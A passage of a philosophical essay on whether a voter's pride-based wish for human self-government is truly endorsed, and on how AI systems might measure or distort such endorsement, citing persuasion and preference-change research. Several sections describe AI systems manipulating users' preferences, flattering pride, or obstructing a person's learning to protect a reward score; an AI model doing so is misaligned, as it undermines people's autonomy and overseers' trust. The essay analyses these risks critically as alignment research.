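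Pride could limit Ana's questions in the same way if wondering whether humans should step aside felt to her like treason, but she has wondered about that for weeks. Her mistake would also harm different people. The wife suffers most of the harm from her low opinion of herself, whereas the patients would suffer if Ana overestimated humanity.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new preference adaptive because it adjusts, without his noticing, to what he can get. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available. Ana's wish doesn't fit the fox's pattern, since human authorship is within reach and she only has to vote no. It is closer to the opposite pattern, which Elster also noticed, of wanting something more because it is forbidden or out of reach. She might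 ask whether she had this wish before the AI made its offer.

A different voter resembles the fox. He used to want humans in charge, but now he thinks machines will end up running everything anyway and has come to feel that it doesn't matter. His acceptance may be sincere and still be sour grapes. An AI that discounted Ana's refusal because of its origin, but counted his acceptance in full, would apply the test to only one of them.

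Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes these from the rest. This seems right about someone who loses the use of her legs, gives up climbing, and after some years prefers chess. It would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really like chess. If endorsement can show that an adapted preference is worth pursuing, it should be able to show the same about a preference that comes from pride, including Ana's wish.

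Bruckner's criterion requires endorsement to be a separate check on the preference, and it may not be one. The fox may approve of his new taste because it spares him disappointment, which is also why he acquired it. The Deferential Wife may approve of her deference because she is deferential.

### When pride approves of pride

This objection is stronger for pride than for most motives. A man can envy his colleague and be thoroughly ashamed of it, because envy doesn't make him reluctant to admit that envy is bad. But Ana would feel humbled if she concluded that her lifelong wish was mere vanity, and proud people avoid feeling humbled. Pride therefore gives her a motive to approve of the wish whatever its merits, and she may have endorsed it after weeks of thought because she couldn't bear any other conclusion.

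Pride can also lead people to disown the wish. Ana's neighbor disowned his pride and may have enjoyed finding that he was above it. So the critic can't assume that people who disown the wish have judged it more honestly than people who endorse it.

Critical theory, a tradition of social thought that began in the city of Frankfurt, has a test for acceptance of this kind. Raymond Geuss analyzed the tradition in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), and Bernard Williams took up the test in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Suppose a king's subjects accept his rule as just, but only because he runs the schools, which teach that it is. Their acceptance does nothing to justify his rule, because his power produced it. In practice we can ask whether they would still accept his rule if they properly understood how they came to accept it.

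For the king's subjects, the principle and the question probably give the same result, because the subjects stop believing when they learn about the schools. In Ana's case, the results may differ. She knows that her wish comes from pride and hasn't given it up, so she passes if we ask the question about her wish. But if pride also produced her approval of the wish, then under the principle her approval doesn't count, however well she understands it.

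The principle was designed for cases where some people have power over others and benefit from being obeyed. It applies directly to the party with the slogan, which taught people to approve of an arrangement that would put it in charge of the ministries. Ana's pride isn't a ruler, and nobody arranged for her to have it. A critic can still apply the principle to her, but he needs a reason to think that approval is worthless whenever it comes from the thing being approved of, even if no one is using anyone.

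That seems much too strong. A father who asks himself whether it's good to love his daughter as much as he does will answer yes, out of love. A scientist approves of curiosity partly because she is curious about where it leads. We don't discount either endorsement. Street explains why we can't avoid such cases altogether. When we reflect on our values, we can only assess some of them by others, which we hold fixed while we do it. If an endorsement counted only when it didn't depend on attitudes the person already had, no endorsement would ever count.

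*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* offers another reply. If recognizing good reasons helps shape people's moral beliefs, then an explanation that mentions only other causes is incomplete, just as it would be for competent mathematicians' beliefs. An explanation of Ana's endorsement that mentions only pride may be incomplete in the same way, because during those weeks she also thought about the patients, the border, and what people learn by governing themselves. To show that pride alone produced her approval, the critic must show that none of this thinking made any difference.

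But the king's subjects could give the same replies. They too started from attitudes they already had, and may have thought about order and peace. That all reflection starts somewhere doesn't show that every starting point is equally good, and we still need a way to distinguish Ana's approval from theirs.

### Finding support that doesn't come from pride

An endorsement is circular if it depends entirely on the attitude it is meant to support. To find out whether Ana's is circular, it would help to check whether she still approves of her wish when she isn't feeling proud, and whether her other values support it.

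Pigliucci describes someone who loses interest in her old friends and then realizes that the change began when she started taking antidepressants. He points out that the drug may have let her notice things about people that she hadn't considered, and that she may keep her new preference after she stops taking it. If she does, we have much less reason to attribute the preference to the drug.

Ana can't get rid of her pride, but it does rise and fall. In a dull month when nobody has insulted humanity, she may hardly feel her wish. That alone doesn't matter, because the check is whether she still approves of having the wish. A man who isn't angry today can still be glad that he gets angry at cruelty. If Ana still thinks during such a month that it's good that she wants people to run things, then wounded pride isn't what sustains her approval. If her approval fades along with the wish and returns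 with the next insult, wounded pride probably does sustain it.

Ana can also consider a case where pride would lead her to oppose self-government. Imagine that explorers find a gentle people on another planet who manage their affairs rather badly. Humans could govern them much better for the next century and save many of them from an early death, and doing so would flatter human pride. If Ana thinks that humans should offer medicine and otherwise let these people govern themselves, she values self-government even where it does nothing for humanity's rank. If she would take over without hesitation, that is some evidence that her wish depends on pride. It isn't conclusive, since she might be moved by loyalty to her own species rather than pride, and that loyalty wouldn't extend to these people.

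People don't always judge better when they are calm. Someone who is furious about an injustice may see it more clearly than she will once she has calmed down, and perhaps people who feel no pride underrate what they would lose under AI direction. So it is best for Ana to compare how a reason seems to her when her pride is stung with how it seems when her pride is quiet. She should be suspicious of any reason that convinces her only when she is stung, but she needn't reject a reason because she first noticed it then. Chemists accept the ring structure of benzene even though Kekulé said it came to him in a dream.

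We need the second check because she might approve of her wish in calm moments only out of habit. Suppose she says that people should learn to settle their own borders. She could have adopted this reason out of pride, which would make it the kind of rationalization that Kahane describes. To find out, we can see whether she applies the principle when no machine is involved and when doing so is to her disadvantage. Suppose her town council botches the drains and floods her cellar, and a competent firm from the capital offers to take over the council's work. We can ask whether she sides with the council. We can also ask whether she lets her son finish his crooked bookcase himself. If she wants people to learn by running things badly only when an AI offers to run them well, the principle explains little of her wish.

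An attitude that started badly can gain support later, as one of Schechter's examples shows. A man learns that he prefers jazz to pop because, as a teenager, he wanted to be different. Schechter reports that people resist counting the origin against the preference more in this case than in any of the others. That may be because they imagine that the man has spent thirty years listening, can now hear what the drummer is doing, and would keep listening even if everyone else took up jazz. Ana's wish might have a similar history if it began in pride and she has since found things in human self-government that she would value even without the pride.

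Her other values might also support the wish only up to a point. In the invented example with three arrangements for the century, human direction beat shared direction only when Ana's weight on authorship was above 0.4. Suppose her concern for self-government alone would give authorship a weight of 0.35, and pride raises it to 0.5. Then she has reason apart from pride to endorse shared direction, but her preference for human direction over shared direction depends on pride and on her approval of pride.

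If neither check reveals any support outside pride, Ana can still say, like the father, that she stands by her attitude and doesn't need another attitude to support it. Frankfurt would accept this, and it may be enough to make the wish hers. But the father's love has much outside support, since his daughter needs him and he has promised to look after her. Ana's wish and her approval of it would both rest only on her pride.

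## How endorsement is measured, and how an AI could produce it

Both checks on Ana's endorsement rely on her own answers. An AI that tries to honor what she endorses also needs her answers, and the way it asks can change them.

### Experiments close to Ana's case

Nobody seems to have told people that their wish for human authorship comes from pride and then recorded whether they kept it. The closest experiments cover parts of this question.

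*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment on whether people value making a decision apart from what they get out of it. Participants could choose a project themselves or delegate the choice to someone else, and they stated the minimum effort the other person had to make before they would delegate. The researchers later presented the two options as lotteries, with no decision rights attached, and asked participants what each lottery was worth to them. At the minimum effort they had stated, participants on average valued the lottery from delegating more than the one from keeping control. They had therefore been giving up money to decide for themselves.

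Like these participants, Ana gives up results to keep a decision. But they were deciding about their own projects, for small sums, and the alternative was letting another person decide, whereas Ana will have one vote among billions. The method also can't show why people wanted control. Some may have been proud, and others may just have disliked depending on a stranger.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck studied a situation closer to Ana's when she learns about her pride. Participants said which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule that a participant had accepted, the researchers pointed this out and let her reconsider both the choice and the rule. Many people changed the choice to fit the rule. Ana kept her wish, but that doesn't make her unreasonable. She has cared about it all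 her life, while participants probably had no such attachment to a lottery. Participants who heard that their answers conflicted may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to fix the conflict.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) gives more reason to doubt Ana's answers. Participants filled in a paper survey of moral opinions, and a magician's trick with the page then reversed the meaning of some of the statements. When asked to explain their answers, most participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. If people can argue well for views they never held, Ana's ability to defend her wish is weak evidence that she endorses it. Her weeks of thought are better evidence, because she had time to notice if the view wasn't hers. Her neighbor, who has never thought about his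 wish, might defend it just as well as she does, and might also have defended its opposite.

### Asking is already an influence

Kanwal and Tran review research on how questions shape preferences. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences also depend on the order of the questions and on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Making a choice can itself change what people want, because they often come to value the option they chose more highly and the ones they rejected less, especially when their preferences were weak or uncertain.

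An AI could ask Ana, "Would you let people die so that human committees can stay in charge?" It could also ask, "Would you let a machine decide where your country ends?" Both questions fairly describe the same vote. After weeks of thought, Ana may take the same side whichever question she hears, which would be evidence that her view doesn't depend on the wording. Someone new to the issue may form her view as she answers, in which case the AI's choice of question helps cause that view. She may have no earlier endorsement that a better question could reveal.

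### What an AI can do in a quarter of an hour

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

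The strongest human group was made up of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the human groups.

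These were ordinary policy questions, and most participants had probably spent less time on them than Ana has spent on her wish. The AIs' advantage over humans was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. We can't convert these figures into a change in the weight Ana gives to human authorship. But in the earlier numerical example, shared direction came first once that weight fell from just above 0.4 to just below it, so a modest push could change the ranking.

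The AIs seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI also lost its advantage over the debaters, who by then had practiced against the AI that beat them.

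This is a problem for any attempt to improve Ana's endorsement by giving her facts, as Brandt's test does, because a persuasive AI also gives her many facts. Supposedly the test informs her and the AI steers her, but Ana might not notice the difference. In the experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Even if every claim were true, an AI could steer her by talking about the patients for an hour and mentioning the border in one sentence.

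When the researchers asked 2,782 participants about the same policies again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. So it would be wise to ask Ana again long after any conversation about her wish. If she disowns the wish right after the conversation but holds it again months later, we should attribute her first answer largely to the conversation. Waiting doesn't help, though, if the vote is the next day. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation, and an AI raised more than professional fundraisers did. The charity already had that money when a follow-up four and a half months later found no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

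An AI that is running human affairs for the century could also talk to Ana every week. The experiments measured the effect of isolated conversations with strangers, so we can't use them to estimate how far her views would drift after ten years of advice from a system she has good reason to trust.

### Approval now and regret later

Persuaders in experiments are assigned a side, but an ordinary assistant without one may still replace a person's judgment with its own when she asks it to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers had AI models classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves, and checked the main classifier against human ratings.

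The researchers looked for three kinds of risk: that the assistant would distort a user's picture of reality, that a user would hand over her value judgments, and that she would hand over actions that ought to express her values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and how to live, occurring in about 8 percent of them. Users who handed over moral judgments usually did so willingly. They asked the assistant whether they were in the wrong and rarely disputed its verdict.

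The researchers then examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were rated favorably more often than average. Ratings were much lower when there were signs that users had actually made judgments or taken actions that weren't true to their values. For example, people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

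The study doesn't follow the same users over time, so this doesn't prove that people approve at the time and regret it later. The classifier often relied on the user's regret to detect an untrue judgment or action, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. Users who adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them and rated the conversations favorably. Sharma and colleagues add that people who regret something may never come back to tell the assistant, and that some users may want to defer. Deferring needn't conflict with a person's values. Ana's neighbor, who wanted the AI to take over, might be acting on his own values when he lets it decide.

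The ratings show that a thumbs-up is poor evidence of endorsement. If Ana asked an assistant whether her wish was just vanity, she might well rate a confident verdict highly, whichever way it went. A developer who trained the assistant to earn such ratings would encourage it to give verdicts. The researchers tested for this effect using a model that Anthropic trained to predict preferred answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite answers that take over the user's judgment, choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make such answers much more or less common.

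The risk is greater if the system knows whom it is talking to. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports systems that learn each person's preferences, but also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own aims gradually become the user's. An AI that knew about Ana's pride could appeal to it rather than argue against it, by telling her that only a truly great species would have the confidence to let go.

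### Scoring by the preferences she ends up with

An AI may learn to change people without anyone intending it, because its training rewards the results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so the assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than nagging does. In the end she eats badly and is truly content. She now endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

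To analyze such cases, the researchers let the way a person scores events change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. A designer must then choose which version of the person's scoring to use. An obvious choice is the last version, since people often understand their lives better in retrospect. The researchers compare this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

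Ana's numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose her preferences alone decide how the century is run, and she starts by weighting results and human authorship equally. If the AI leaves her preferences alone, humans direct the century, which scores 80. If it talks her out of her wish, so that her weights become 0.9 for results and 0.1 for authorship, she accepts AI direction, which scores 90 by her new preferences and 50 by her old ones. The table also includes a case where the AI flatters her pride until authorship has a weight of 0.75.

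| What the AI does | Who directs | Score by her first weights | Score by her last weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | Humans | 80 | 80 |
| Talks her out of the wish | AI | 50 | 90 |
| Flatters her pride | Humans | 80 | 90 |

An AI that maximizes the last column has a reason to change her values, but no particular reason to take over. It can reach 90 by lowering her weight on authorship by 0.4 or by raising it by 0.25. If both kinds of persuasion are equally easy per step, raising it through flattery takes less persuasion. Someone who cared only about results, or only about authorship, could have a century that scored 100, while the best score for a person with a weight of 0.4 on authorship is 76. Under this rule, the AI therefore has most reason to remove her ambivalence, even though being torn between the patients and self-government is a reasonable response to a hard choice.

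Scoring each period by Ana's preferences at the time doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the AI directs the century from the start and she comes to endorse this after ten years. The first decade scores 50 and every later one scores 90, whereas human direction would have scored 80 throughout. The totals are equal after four decades, and after ten the AI is ahead by 860 to 800. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example about Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would enjoy conspiracy videos if he were one. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each step accepts one bad step to convert him, because his later satisfaction makes up for the loss.

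A designer could make the AI look only a short way ahead, so that it would gain nothing by winning Ana over. This removes some bad incentives, but not all, and it can create others. For example, a video site that optimizes only for the next click will recommend clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period has a reason to avoid it, because users lose trust. A short horizon would also be a strange requirement for an AI whose job is to plan a century.

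### Scoring by the preferences she began with

The natural response is to score outcomes by what Ana wanted before the AI changed her mind. Talking her out of the wish then earns the AI 50 instead of 80, so it gains nothing by doing so. For someone worried about manipulation, this is a large improvement.

But it treats everything she learns as a mistake. Suppose she spends her year in the hospital, without anyone pressing her, and comes back with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. By her new preferences, AI direction scores 90 and human direction 64. The AI refuses to do what she now asks because it still uses the old weights. It also has an incentive to prevent her from changing her mind. If her vote decides the matter, going to the hospital could lower the AI's score by 30 points, so it might find her something else to do that year. If she went anyway, it might try to revive her pride afterwards.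 Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, and later recovered, the AI would try to make him one again.

Using people's first preferences doesn't always stop an AI from changing them, either. In another of the researchers' examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. The AI encourages him because that is what he wants. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps him writing because he used to want it. Ana's wish could end this way. The AI might help human beings run the century as she asked, and after thirty years of committee work she might be sick of it. An AI that scored the result by her first weights would still tell her it was going well.

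Perhaps the score should come from the preferences Ana would have developed without the AI. Her preferences can still develop under this standard, and changes the AI caused don't count, but neither do good changes that only an AI could help her make. The standard is also hard to apply because Ana has lived with a reliable AI for years, and some of her views probably depend on that. Her belief that it would plan the century well certainly does. We could imagine an Ana who had never met the AI, but she would have no settled opinion about its offer.

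### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran treat a person's final approval as one of five constraints on the AI, not as the measure of its success. That constraint alone would permit the AI to talk Ana out of her wish, because she would be content when she looked back. The constraint against conflict among her preferences wouldn't prevent this either, since her preferences would conflict less than before.

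The protection has to come from another constraint, which limits the AI's influence. The AI compares the preferences it expects Ana to have under its plan with those it expects under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The difference must stay within a total budget and must not grow too fast. If the budget for Ana's weight on authorship were 0.2, a push from 0.5 to 0.1 would exceed it. But so would a change of the same size during a year in the hospital, if the AI had arranged it. The rule measures only the size of the change, although its cause also matters.

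The simplest version also has a technical gap, because it compares only average expected preferences. Suppose an AI had an even chance of driving her weight down to 0.1 or up to 0.9. The average would stay at 0.5, so the measure would show no influence, even though she would end up with an extreme preference either way. A designer could close this gap by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

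Under another constraint, the AI must not increase a person's factual errors where they affect what she wants. This rules out lies about the patients but not a one-sided selection of truths. Under the last constraint, the AI should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This would help Ana most, because it counts against any handover that would be hard to reverse. It might favor a trial decade, after which people could take the work back.

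Ana's own opinion of how she may be changed is missing. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call such opinions preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They distinguish permissible change from manipulation, and draw on the idea that manipulation fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. If someone changes Ana without her noticing, she can't correctly understand why she wants what she wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences can't be stated directly in their framework, because each version of a person scores events and none scores the change from one version to another.

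Ana could state her terms in advance. She might agree to be changed by the hospital, the border commission, and arguments she can check, but not by flattery or anything the AI wouldn't describe to her beforehand. An AI that kept to these terms could accept her new weights if she acquired them in a way she had approved. It would avoid the worst of both ways of scoring. But her terms could be bad. If she set them out of pride, she might refuse to hear any argument from a machine, and by following them, the AI would protect her pride from correction.

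### Measuring without steering

Armstrong saw this difficulty early and suggested in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that the AI use only data it can't influence, such as how a person behaved during the past year, so that it couldn't alter the preferences it was trying to learn. This is a sensible rule for ordinary preferences, but it works less well for endorsement, because people's daily behavior seldom shows what they think of their own motives. Ana may have written some angry letters that year about people who call humans obsolete, but done nothing to show whether she was ashamed of the letters. Armstrong also considered using what a person would have said that year if asked, but noted that the AI could then influence the result by choosing the questions. Old data also reflects only Ana's earlier views, which has the same disadvantages as letting the first Ana be the judge.

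An AI that asks only the short hypothetical questions of his later agenda can't produce 37 claims. It can still choose the wording, but we can check whether that affects the answers by asking each question in several ways. We could also limit the AI to human length and speed, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. It would still be about as persuasive as a very good debater, which is too persuasive for someone conducting a survey.

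The opposite remedy is to help people think before they answer. Blair, Larson and Law tested this in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent pick apples among its neighbors' orchards and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system prompted each participant to respond to a language model's guesses about which features they were relying on and its suggestions of others to consider. In the second study, nine participants did the same for a self-driving car that had to choose whom to harm. The participants then judged 50 more cases, and the researchers tested how well the system predicted those judgments.

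With the reflective dialogue, the system was right 68 percent of the time in the first study, against 59 percent for a similar system without one. These figures weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, because one kind was more common. In the second study, the figures were 65 and 53 percent. The samples are small and the tasks are very different from choosing who runs a century, but the improvement is encouraging. For the car, a simple model trained on 30 of each person's own choices did better than dialogue, reaching 79 percent.

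A more serious problem is that participants judged the test cases after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. If the system then predicted their new judgments correctly, it got credit for accuracy about a view it had helped form. The revisions may have been improvements, since people often think better when someone points out what they have missed, but the accuracy figures would be the same if they weren't. To separate these cases, the researchers could also have collected judgments before the dialogue and again some months later.

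The same design would suit Ana's society. Before the vote, some people could discuss the offer with an AI that raises the considerations against human authorship first, and others with an AI that starts with those in favor. A third group could talk only to other people. If the groups' answers differed widely, we would know that the answers depended heavily on who asked and in what order, and nobody should treat them as settled endorsements. If the answers were similar and stayed that way for a year, it would be much harder to say that an AI had produced them. We would learn about people in general but not about Ana in particular, since she can go through only one of the conversations.

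It would also help if the AI that asks the questions had rewards that didn't depend on the answers. Ana's AI would accept a refusal, but if its designer rewards it for a high score on the century, it has a stake in what she says. A separate system could do the planning. It would then be easier to apply Gerald Dworkin's test of whether someone else has influenced her endorsement too decisively for it to count as her own, because fewer of the influences on her would come from parties with a stake in her answer.

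People could ask the questions instead, but they would steer Ana too, and the debaters show that some people are good at it. She may reasonably mind this less than being steered by an AI, because people who persuade each other before a vote are already doing what she wants people to do.
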